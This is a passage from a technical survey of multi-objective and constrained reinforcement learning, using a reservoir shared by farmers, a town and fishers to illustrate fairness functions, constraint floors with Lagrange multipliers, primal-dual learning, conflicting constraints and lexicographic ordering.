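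| GPI-LS | 12.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 5.6 | 19.8 | 51.5 |
| Gini, basic | 6.6 | 31.3 | 48.0 |
| Gini with memory | 11.7 | 33.5 | 52.2 |
| Gini with memory and chance | 15.4 | 36.1 | 51.1 |

Siddique and colleagues consider a larger set an advantage because it gives users more choice. A Gini function treats stakeholders as interchangeable and gives more weight to those who are worse off, but it leaves the exact weights open. The set can stay large because the user still has to choose a weight for every position in the ranking, and each new stakeholder adds a position.

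Siddique and colleagues also state that the convex coverage set always contains a best policy for a Gini function. This is true if lotteries are available and the set includes them. Without lotteries, the reservoir is a counterexample, because R is best under the Gini function with weights of 3, 2 and 1 but not under any weighted sum. A designer who needs fixed plans could miss the fairest one by searching only the convex coverage set.

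None of these three approaches would show the town plan Q while its return is measured in weeks. The designer can fix this by adding each stakeholder's own best undominated policy to the short list, which lengthens the list by at most one policy per stakeholder. These additions matter even if nobody expects them to win, because the options on a list can change the result of a vote. Without Q, the town also cannot see that it is giving up 5 of a possible 9.

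## Guaranteeing each stakeholder a minimum

Plan P in the reservoir example has the highest total, but it gives the town only 1. The town can more easily state the minimum average return it needs, such as 4, than guess how much larger its weight should be. A designer can then accept only policies that meet this minimum, or floor.

### Floors and their prices

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses the same model as a MOMDP, but the system maximises only one return, and each of the others must reach its floor. If the farmers' return is $V_1$ and $c_i$ is the floor for stakeholder $i$, the problem is

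$$\max_{\pi} \ V_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge c_i \ \text{ for } i = 2, \dots, d$$

If the environment is known, the designer can solve a linear program over the occupancy measure (the discounted visits to each state and action), with one constraint for each stakeholder's minimum, as in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025).

Suppose the town's floor is 4 and the fishers' is 5. No single plan meets both, since P, S and T give the town less than 4, while Q and R give the fishers only 4. A lottery that picks P, Q and S with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $s$ can meet both. The fishers get $4 + 4s$, so $s$ must be at least 1/4. Raising $s$ above that would lower the farmers' return, so $s = 1/4$. The town then gets exactly 4 if $q = 5/16$, which leaves $p = 7/16$. The expected returns are (5.44, 4, 5).

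The standard way to solve larger problems is to replace each floor by a charge for missing it. The resulting formula is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) = V_1^{\pi} + \sum_{i=2}^{d} \lambda_i \left( V_i^{\pi} - c_i \right), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier. For fixed multipliers, maximising $L$ is an ordinary single-reward problem with weights $1, \lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_d$. The maximum of $L$ is never below the best return under the floors, because the multiplier terms never lower $L$ for a policy that meets the floors. The right multipliers minimise this maximum, which then equals the best return under the floors.

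At the reservoir, the weights are 9/8 for the town and 19/16 for the fishers. P, Q and S then all have a weighted sum of 15.875. Subtracting 4 × 9/8 and 5 × 19/16 leaves 5.44, the farmers' return.

A floor's multiplier is the rate at which the farmers' best return falls as that floor rises. Raising the town's floor from 4 to 5 lowers the farmers' return by 9/8, to 4.31, and raising the fishers' floor from 5 to 6 lowers it by 19/16, to 4.25. With the fishers' floor at 5, the town's multiplier is the same for any town floor between 1.5 and 7.5. A town floor below 1.5 doesn't reduce the farmers' return, because their favourite lottery already gives the town that much, and no policy can meet a town floor above 7.5. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best return is a concave function of the floors, so a floor's multiplier never falls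 as that floor rises.

Floors on the stakeholders' own returns can only remove policies from the Pareto front, because any policy that dominates one meeting the floors also meets them. A limit on another quantity can add policies to the front. For example, if a rule about the lake level excluded S, T would no longer be dominated. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines Pareto optimality only among policies that satisfy the limits.

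### Learning the prices

If the environment is unknown, the system can learn the multipliers and the policy together. The usual method is the primal-dual algorithm:

1. Set all multipliers to zero.
2. Find a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multipliers.
3. Run it for a while and measure each stakeholder's average return $\hat V_i$.
4. Update every multiplier with step size $\eta$, then go back to step 2:

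$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\hat V_i - c_i)\right)$$

A stakeholder's multiplier increases when they get less than their floor and decreases when they get more. In step 2, many implementations make one small improvement to the policy instead of solving the whole problem, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

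Suppose the reservoir's operator updates the multipliers after every season with $\eta = 0.1$. The algorithm picks P for four seasons, which raises the multipliers to 1.2 for the town and 0.4 for the fishers. It then picks Q, and it first picks S in season 15. From then on, if ties go to P, the choices repeat every 16 seasons, with seven seasons of P, five of Q and four of S, the same proportions as in the best lottery.

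However, the multipliers never settle. The town's moves between 0.7 and 1.4, and the fishers' between 1.0 and 1.4. If the operator stops the algorithm and keeps the latest plan, that plan misses at least one floor.

The fishers get 4 units instead of 5 in each of the first 14 seasons, and they never fully recover those 14 units. From then on, their cumulative shortfall stays between 10 and 14 units, although their long-run average is 5. This shortfall is roughly the multiplier divided by the step size, so a step size of 0.01 would leave the fishers about 119 units short. Starting the multipliers near 9/8 and 19/16 avoids most of the shortfall, if the operator can estimate those values in advance.

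Some researchers use stricter measures for this reason. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, count only the violations, so later episodes that exceed the minimum cannot cancel earlier ones that fall short. When the constraints are drawn from fixed distributions, the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes therefore about doubles the total violation and halves the average per episode.

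Meeting the floors from the first episode requires prior knowledge. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) assumes the learner already knows a policy that satisfies every limit by some margin. At the reservoir, running Q with probability 0.4 and S with 0.6 would be such a policy, because it gives the town 5.4 and the fishers 6.4, though the farmers would get only 2.2 at first.

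Tolerating small violations makes learning easier. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves a bound on the number of samples needed in this case. The bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints and to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Doubling the number of protected stakeholders would require about twice as many samples, and halving the permitted error would require about four times as many.

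### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small problem in which no fixed weights produce the required policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

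Under the Lagrangian, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step at site 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step at site 2.

| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every chance | Only half the time is left for the sites, which need two thirds |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stay at site 1 | Site 2 gets no time |
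| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stay at site 2 | Site 1 gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay at either site | The base gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | The weights do not favour the right policy over any other |

If one multiplier is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the site with the lower one gets no time.

This is consistent with the supporting-weights theorem, because the right policy is among the best under weights of (1, 1, 1). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a single reward function that stays the same over time cannot express a class of problems that includes CMDPs.

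Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the multipliers part of the state. They train one policy $\pi(s, \boldsymbol{\lambda})$ on random combinations of states and multipliers to maximise the weighted reward for each combination. After training, the agent starts with multipliers of zero. For as long as it runs, it alternates between acting for a fixed number of steps and updating the multipliers as in the primal-dual algorithm.

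In the monitoring problem, the trained agent always leaves site 1 when $\lambda_1$ is below 1 and always stays when $\lambda_1$ is above both 1 and $\lambda_2$. Neither behaviour is right on its own, but switching between them gives site 1 a third of the time on average. The multiplier acts as a memory of how much time the agent still owes each site. A fixed route could achieve the same without randomness: base, site 1, site 1, base, site 2, site 2. It also needs memory, because at the base the agent must know which site it visited last.

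The method guarantees that, with probability one, the long-run average of every protected reward reaches its floor, and that the expected average of the maximised reward is within an amount proportional to $\eta$ of the best possible. The main assumptions are that some policy exceeds every floor by a positive margin, the rewards are bounded, the returns measured in each period are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run returns, and training finds the best policy for any values of the multipliers. A smaller step size brings the result closer to the best possible but, as at the reservoir, increases the early debt.

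An ordinary primal-dual method that improves its policy gradually also meets the floors on average if it keeps learning while in use, but it reacts slowly. In one run, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 periods, and the policy took about 8,000 more periods to change because it had to be relearned. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' trained policy switches at once. In a larger test with four areas and floors of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every floor.

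This design is also useful for negotiation, because the designer can change a floor after training by changing one number in the update. A floor only subtracts a constant from the weighted reward, so it does not change which policy is best for given multipliers. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) pursues a similar aim by separating what the system has learned about the environment from the costs, so that a trained model adapts quickly to new constraints.

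### Whether multipliers are just weights

The Lagrangian is a weighted sum, and the solution at the reservoir maximises one with weights of 1, 9/8 and 19/16. The objection that floors only hide the weights is therefore right about the algebra.

But these weights, which are the earlier (16, 18, 19) divided by 16, do not determine the policy. Floors of 4 and 5 give the same multipliers as floors of 5 and 4.5 but lead to a different lottery, so the floors determine what each stakeholder gets.

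When circumstances change, the floors also determine the new weights. Suppose a drought cuts the town's return under Q from 9 to 7. An operator who keeps the old weights stops using Q, since P and S now score higher, and the town gets at most 3. An operator who keeps the floors raises the probability of using Q from 5/16 to 5/12. The town still gets 4, the farmers get 4.5, and the town's multiplier rises from 9/8 to 3/2.

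Floors also avoid the problem of units. If the town counts in half-weeks, its floor becomes 8 and its multiplier halves, but the operator runs the same lottery. Setting the floors is now the value judgement, and the town can at least recognise it as one.

### Which return to maximise

A CMDP treats stakeholders unequally because, once every floor is met, the stakeholder whose return the system maximises gets everything that is left. The results below are for a floor of 4 for each of the three stakeholders.

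| Return to maximise | Farmers | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 6.63 | 4 | 4 |
| Town | 4 | 6.33 | 4 |
| Fishers | 4 | 4 | 6.21 |

Maximising one return while setting floors on the others makes sense when the maximised return measures performance on a task and the floors are side conditions. For example, a delivery robot could maximise speed subject to a minimum level of pedestrian safety. This approach is harder to justify when all the returns belong to people with equal claims. The designer could then maximise something other than one party's return.

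In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) maximise the groups' total reward while requiring a minimum for each group. They treat learning as a game between a learner, which looks for the best policy under the current multipliers, and a regulator, which puts the whole multiplier budget on the group furthest below its minimum. The regulator only has to find that group, so the method can handle very many overlapping groups, such as all combinations of race, gender and income. In a test on a small network with three groups, all three reached the minimum within a few rounds. Raising the minimum made the groups' rewards more equal but lowered the total.

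With floors of 4 at the reservoir, maximising the total still gives everything above the floors to the farmers. If the town reports in half-weeks, that surplus all goes to the town. The choice of units therefore still matters, but only for how the surplus is divided.

Eaton and colleagues note that the objective can be to maximize the common minimum. At the reservoir, this gives every stakeholder 4.79. That leaves no surplus to divide, but maximizing the minimum requires all returns to be on a comparable scale.

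### Setting the floors

Engineers often find it easier to state minimums than weights. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and performed well, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

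Their alternative is to state each limit as a frequency and let the algorithm find the multipliers. "At most 1% of the time" has a clear meaning, but a limit on an accumulated return is often hard to interpret. To set a limit on a return, some researchers first train a system without constraints to see what range of values is realistic. The town's floor could be stated as a frequency too, as a maximum share of weeks with water restrictions.

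The level of a stakeholder's floor determines how much others lose. If the fishers' floor is 5 and the town may choose its own, the town can ask for 7.5 and leave the farmers with 1.5. The town therefore has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and someone else has to judge the claim. One possible reference point is what each party received before the system existed, which is easy to check but protects whoever was already doing well.

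The trade-off rates let the operator tell the town that its last unit leaves the farmers with 9/8 less, and the parties can then discuss whether it is worth that much. They still have to decide for themselves how weeks of water compare with tonnes of grain.

Some minimums have to be estimated from data. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) studies a learner that sees only random samples of each threshold, as an operator would if the town's needs varied from week to week.

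### Averages and single seasons

The floors so far apply to expected returns. Under the lottery that gives the town 4 on average, the town gets a return of 1 in seven of every 16 seasons, 3 in four of them and 9 in the other five. It is below its floor in 69% of seasons, and the fishers are below theirs in 75%.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) compares limits on the average cost, the cost of every episode, the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, and the average amount by which episodes exceed it. The method adds the cost so far to the state and penalises episodes that go over the threshold. With no penalty the limit has no effect, and with an infinite penalty no episode may exceed the threshold.

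The stricter limits leave the farmers worse off. Suppose the town and the fishers must each average at least 4, and the operator also limits how often the town may fall below 4 in a season.

| Seasons in which the town may fall below 4 | Best lottery | Farmers' return |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (63% occur) | 0.625 P, 0.375 Q | 6.63 |
| At most 50% | 0.5 P, 0.3 Q, 0.2 R | 6.10 |
| At most 25% | 0.25 P, 0.15 Q, 0.6 R | 5.05 |
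| None | R | 4.00 |

Plan R becomes an option again once individual seasons matter. Each increase of 10 percentage points in bad seasons gives the farmers another 0.42. If the town cannot store water, the bottom row of the table may be the only real guarantee.

Eaton and colleagues note the same weakness in their own method: individual policies in the lottery it returns may fall far below the floors. They propose counting only shortfalls, not surpluses. But they apply this rule after averaging over the lottery, and they note in their appendix that it leaves the set of acceptable lotteries unchanged. The first lottery in the table would still pass. To exclude it, the designer has to apply the rule to each policy or season before averaging.

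A stakeholder can also meet an average floor while being served badly in some situations, if it is served well enough in others. Suppose only the town has a floor, again of 4. Between P and R, the operator must choose R, because P gives the town only 1. Now suppose that half of all years are wet and the operator always runs Q in them, so the choice between P and R applies only to dry years. P now gives the town 5 on average, which meets the floor, and gives the farmers 5.5, compared with 2.5 under R. The CMDP therefore selects P, and the town still gets 1 in every dry year.

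*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this kind of reversal to CMDPs violating the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Because of this violation, the best policy can also depend on how likely each starting state is. A separate floor for dry years would protect the town but make the farmers even worse off.

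### When the floors conflict

At the reservoir, the three stakeholders cannot all have a floor of 5, because if the town and the fishers each get 5, the farmers get at most 4.31. Any two of the floors can be met together. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) defines a conflict as a set of constraints with no joint solution, and a maximal relaxation as a set that has a joint solution but loses it if any further constraint is added. By these definitions, the three floors form a conflict and each pair of them is a maximal relaxation.

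Conflicts are likely when nobody has checked the floors against each other. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) warns that learning the floors from data can make an impossible combination more likely. The primal-dual algorithm handles conflicts badly because some multipliers keep rising until the return that the system is supposed to maximise hardly counts. Ding and colleagues saw a similar result when they set impossible floors in a monitoring problem. A standard method produced a policy that ignored the area where the robot was meant to spend as much time as possible.

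Someone has to give way, and there are several ways to decide who.

| Response to three floors of 5 | Farmers | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the farmers' floor | 4.31 | 5 | 5 |
| Drop the town's floor | 5 | 4.39 | 5 |
| Drop the fishers' floor | 5 | 5 | 4.42 |
| Lower all floors equally | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| Minimise the sum of squared cuts | 4.81 | 4.79 | 4.78 |
| Same, but the town's squared cut counts double | 4.77 | 4.87 | 4.73 |

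The last two rows follow the idea behind Ding and colleagues' method. The designer chooses a penalty for lowering each floor, and the algorithm learns the policy and the size of the cuts together. It lowers a floor until a further small cut would add as much to the penalty as to the maximised return. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the same balance to constraints on training language models. In Ding and colleagues' monitoring test, the resulting policy divided its time among all three areas.

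The cost function brings back weights, which depend on units, because it sets how a missing week of water compares with a missing tonne of grain. It can also lower floors that could all be met. Suppose the floors are again 4 for the town and 5 for the fishers, and the cost of each cut is the square of its size. The first small cut then adds almost nothing to the total cost but gives the farmers more than 1 for each unit cut. The algorithm lowers the town to 3.44 and the fishers to 4.41 to raise the farmers from 5.44 to 6.78, even though both floors could be met. A designer who wants real guarantees should first check whether the floors can all be met, and allow cuts only if they cannot.

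Another option is to agree in advance on the order in which minimums will be relaxed if they can't all be met. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a planner that generates many candidate routes and filters them by one constraint at a time, starting with the most important. If a constraint would eliminate all remaining candidates, the planner keeps those that violate it least and ignores the less important constraints for that round.

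In a navigation test, a vehicle could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden area. The planner, which ordered these two constraints by importance, reached the goal in all 40 runs and never violated the more important one. With equal weights, the vehicle violated that constraint in 31 of 40 runs. Carefully tuned weights worked as well as the ordering, so the ordering's advantage is that the designer does not have to tune weights.

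A method that ranked both constraints above the task never violated either, but the vehicle never reached the goal because it could satisfy them by hardly moving. It reached the goal only when that objective was ranked first. Similarly, if the farmers have no guaranteed minimum of their own, the town and the fishers can use up everything the reservoir provides.

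## Ranking objectives in strict order

When minimums conflict, a ranking can determine which one to relax. Lexicographic optimisation ranks the returns themselves. The system maximises the most important return, uses the second only to choose between policies that tie on the first, and so on down the list.

Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all available policies. Each objective in turn removes the policies that fall too far short of the best remaining one:

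$$\Pi_i = \Big\{ \pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;:\; V_i^{\pi} \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi'} - \epsilon_i \Big\}$$

The permitted loss $\epsilon_i$, also called slack, is zero in a strict order. At the reservoir, an operator who puts the farmers first must choose P, because no other plan gives them 10. Putting the town first gives Q, and putting the fishers first gives S.

### Learning with ranked objectives

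*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) traces the ranking of objectives in sequential decisions back to work from the 1970s. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) brought ranked objectives to reinforcement learning with the example of a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. The donkey wants to lose neither, so it stays where it is and starves.

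Their solution ranks food above guarding the plates, but counts food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. Among the policies that keep it alive, the best one loses the fewest plates. The cap makes these policies tie on food. Without it, the donkey would always prefer a little more food, and guarding the plates would hardly ever matter.

If Q-learning maximises each objective separately over all actions, it credits lower-ranked objectives with returns they will never get. In the two-step reservoir season, one spring gate setting gives (9, 1, 3) and another gives (0, 9, 3). A separate maximum would credit the town with 9, but an operator who puts the farmers first will always pick the first setting, which gives the town 1.

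Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore restrict the maximum. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate $Q_i$ for each objective. In state $s$, it starts with the set $\Delta_1(s)$ of all actions and filters it one objective at a time, with a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\Delta_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{ a \in \Delta_i(s) \;:\; Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \Big\}$$

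The update for objective $i$ considers only the actions that survive the filters of all higher objectives:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a') \Big]$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
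3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
4. The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, which also means that the system must try every action in every state infinitely often.
5. The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state.

The tolerance must be positive because the estimates for two equally good actions almost never match exactly during learning. The 1998 algorithm corresponds to a tolerance of zero, so a tiny error can break a tie and keep the lower objectives from affecting the choice. Read literally, the fifth condition can't be met when there is an exact tie, because the smallest difference is then zero. But lower objectives only matter when there are ties. The proof seems to need only the smallest nonzero difference, though designers rarely know that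 number in advance.

For other tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove only that the first and second returns each end up at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below their values under the strict order. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss could be as large as 10, the most the farmers could get at the reservoir. This bound does not extend to the third objective or any below it, because a slightly looser filter can let through an action that is a little better for the second objective but much worse for the third.

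For large problems, the system adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first and second returns at the same time, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the first close to the level it has reached. It learns lower-priority objectives more slowly. Each update therefore follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that keep changing. Unlike in an ordinary CMDP, the designer doesn't have to know beforehand what level of the first return is attainable.

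### Results in practice

Gábor and colleagues tested their approach on tic-tac-toe, ranking the result of the game above finishing quickly. Against opponents that made some or all of their moves at random, the ranked learner avoided defeat in 96% to 100% of the reachable final positions. A learner with only the first criterion did so in 74% to 76%. The ranked learner did better because its second criterion happened to make untried moves look attractive, not because of the ranking itself. The single-criterion learner did about as well once it used a standard exploration strategy.

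Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards on random problems with 256 or 512 states. They also compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on tasks that put safety first. In a grid with unsafe squares, their Q-learning version was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-adjusting versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

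In a third task, a car had to cross a busy intersection. All the algorithms collided about as often as a driver acting at random, yet they got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A passenger who asked for safety first might prefer a car that stays parked, and a ranking alone doesn't make the system stop when it is doing badly on the top objective.

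### Thresholds, slack and agents that never arrive

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes thresholds from slack with the example of a traveller. Asking to arrive within 30 minutes sets a threshold, while asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time allows slack. Wray and colleagues use slack. A thresholded order, like the donkey's cap on food, replaces the return $V_i$ of every objective except the last with $\min(V_i, c_i)$ before comparing, so all returns at or above the threshold $c_i$ tie.

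Suppose the reservoir's objectives are ranked with the farmers first, then the town, then the fishers. With thresholds of 4 for the farmers and the town, R is chosen because only R meets both. With thresholds of 3, R and S tie on the first two objectives, and S is chosen because it gives the fishers 8.

If the system can meet every threshold, each one guarantees a minimum return. If it can't, the order decides who misses out. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can solve such a problem as a series of CMDPs, adding one threshold at a time until the next can't be met. Slack instead limits how far a return can fall below its best possible value. If a drought cut the farmers' best return from 10 to 7, a threshold of 4 would still give them 4, but a slack of 6 would guarantee them only 1.

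Both devices can fail badly when used in Q-learning. In a small maze from Tercan and Prabhu, the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while the clean route takes four. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$.

- **Threshold of 1.** Only the last step before the goal has a value of 1, because discounting lowers all earlier ones. The agent therefore takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles.
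- **Threshold of 1 without discounting.** Every action is worth 1 as long as the goal remains reachable, so the agent has no reason ever to arrive.
- **Slack.** At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the clean one 0.729, so the slack must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour. One step from the goal, walking on is worth 1. Bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9, and is just as good for avoiding bad tiles. The slack must therefore be below 0.1 to rule out the wall.

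No slack satisfies both requirements unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, and designers usually choose a value close to 1. With a slack of 0.171, the agent can keep bumping into the wall forever. Each bump seems to lose little value because the estimate is for bumping once and then walking on.

Applying the slack to the whole return would rule this out, since an agent that never arrives loses the full 0.9. The problem arises because the loss is allowed again at every step. At a dam with a slack of 0.2 a week, the farmers could lose 5.2 over a 26-week season. A reviewer should ask whether a stated slack applies to each decision or to the total.

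In a longer maze, even an agent that reaches the goal may be unable to make sensible compromises. The maze has four rows of bad tiles, two of them worse than the others, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A natural policy would avoid only the two worst rows. No single threshold or slack for the whole maze produces this policy, because discounting makes the value lost to the same detour depend on how far away the goal is.

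Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and adjusts each change so that it doesn't harm the objectives ranked above it. On a maze of the kind where Q-learning had failed, 4 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs did. Both results improve on an agent that never reaches the goal, but the method is still too unreliable to control a dam.

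Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that this method and the policy-adjusting method of Skalse and colleagues both need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Let $g_i$ be the direction of change that raises return $i$ fastest. With $M$ objectives, their algorithm looks for the change $d$ closest to what the lowest objective wants, among those that don't lower any higher one:

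$$\min_{d} \ \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M$$

If the objectives conflict too much, the only solution is to change nothing, so the algorithm often drops the lowest-ranked objectives for an update and works on the top few. It did better than both earlier methods in a navigation task. Its permitted loss is zero by default, which leaves one less number to tune but means the designer can't soften the order.

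### The axioms behind a strict order

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for losing another. In the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this follows from one of four axioms about how a person compares lotteries:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
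- **Independence:** the axiom that CMDPs violate, by which mixing in a common third option never reverses a preference.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) acts as if they were maximising the expected value of a single number. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, expected utility still works, but each outcome gets a list of numbers. We compare these lists in lexicographic order, where a lower entry counts only when all the higher ones are equal. The order doesn't change if we multiply an entry by the same positive number in every list, or add the same multiple of a higher entry to a lower one, so ranking objectives strictly requires no exchange rate between them.

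Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. They add the axiom that past events do not affect preferences about the future. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ then takes the form

$$\mathbf{u}(e \cdot \tau) = \mathbf{r}(e) + \Gamma(e)\,\mathbf{u}(\tau)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}(e)$ is a list of rewards, and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so lower objectives never affect higher ones. If the process is finite and the diagonal entries are below 1, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, which is not guaranteed in a CMDP.

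Their main application is an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This violates continuity, because no mixture of a good outcome and the disaster is as good as a mediocre safe outcome. Two numbers per outcome are enough to represent such preferences. A safe outcome gets $(0, u)$ and the disaster gets $(-1, 0)$, so the first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of disaster. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when another route is safer, but takes the reward when both routes are equally dangerous.

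The axiom is hard to accept for real risks. People drive to restaurants even though staying at home is safer. At the reservoir, a strict order would require giving up the whole harvest to cut the probability of dam failure by one in a billion. Two policies for a real dam will almost never have exactly the same failure probability, so the harvest would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict orders suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon.

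They also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, even though no single reward can represent a strict order in general. For example, with the five reservoir plans, weights of (1, 1.2, 1) select Q, as does putting the town first.

### Ranking people

When stakeholders are ranked in a strict order, the first gets their favourite plan, however much the others lose, and the others only break ties. There are six ways to order the farmers, the town and the fishers, but they lead to only three plans, P, Q and S. R is never chosen because it is nobody's favourite. With a hundred stakeholders, the preferences of most of them would almost never affect the result.

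A strict order is attractive because it avoids comparing people, but Hall and colleagues' result on welfare rules implies that refusing all such comparisons leads to dictatorship.

A permitted loss softens the dictatorship. The table shows the result when the farmers come first and the operator may not use lotteries.

| Farmers' permitted loss | Plans left | Choice if the town is second | Choice if the fishers are second |
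|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | P | P | P |
| 6 | P, R | R | R |
| 7 | P, R, S | R | S |
| 9 | All five | Q | S |

With a permitted loss of 6, the fishers are indifferent between P and R, so the town, ranked third, decides. With a permitted loss of 9, the farmers have no influence, even though they are still ranked first.

The permitted loss therefore sets the trade-off between the farmers and the town. Lotteries make this plainer, because each unit that the farmers may lose then gives the town 8/9 of a unit. A permitted loss of 5 leads to returns of (5, 5.44, 4) instead of P. The ranking doesn't determine whether the permitted loss should be 5 or 6, so someone still has to decide how much harvest the farmers should give up for the town's water. A designer who publishes the ranking should also publish the permitted loss and the results for nearby values.

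### Ranking by who is worst off

Leximin also uses a strict order, but it ranks positions in the sorted list of returns instead of named people. It compares the plans' lowest returns first, then their second-lowest if those tie, and so on. From best to worst, it ranks the plans R (4, 4, 4), S (3, 3, 8), T (2, 2, 7), P (1, 4, 10) and Q (1, 4, 9), with each plan's returns sorted from lowest to highest.

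Leximin treats people alike, because swapping the farmers' returns with the town's would not change a plan's rank. It also improves on the smallest-entry rule, which ranks P and Q equally. But it compares levels between people, so the choice of units matters again. Like any other strict order, it also allows no trade-offs, so it ranks (4, 4, 4) above (3.99, 100, 100).

The lexicographic Q-learning update doesn't compute leximin as it stands. It needs a fixed order of reward functions, but which stakeholder is worst off can change as returns build up.

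### Ranking kinds of claim

A designer can also rank kinds of claim, such as safety before convenience. At the reservoir, everyone's drinking water could come before anyone's harvest or catch. *Lexicographic Optimisation for Water Resources Planning*, by Weber, Soncini-Sessa and Castelletti, studies a real case like this. Lake Verbano in Italy serves as a reservoir for irrigation and hydropower, and its operators must also control floods and protect the environment. These aims conflict and differ in priority.

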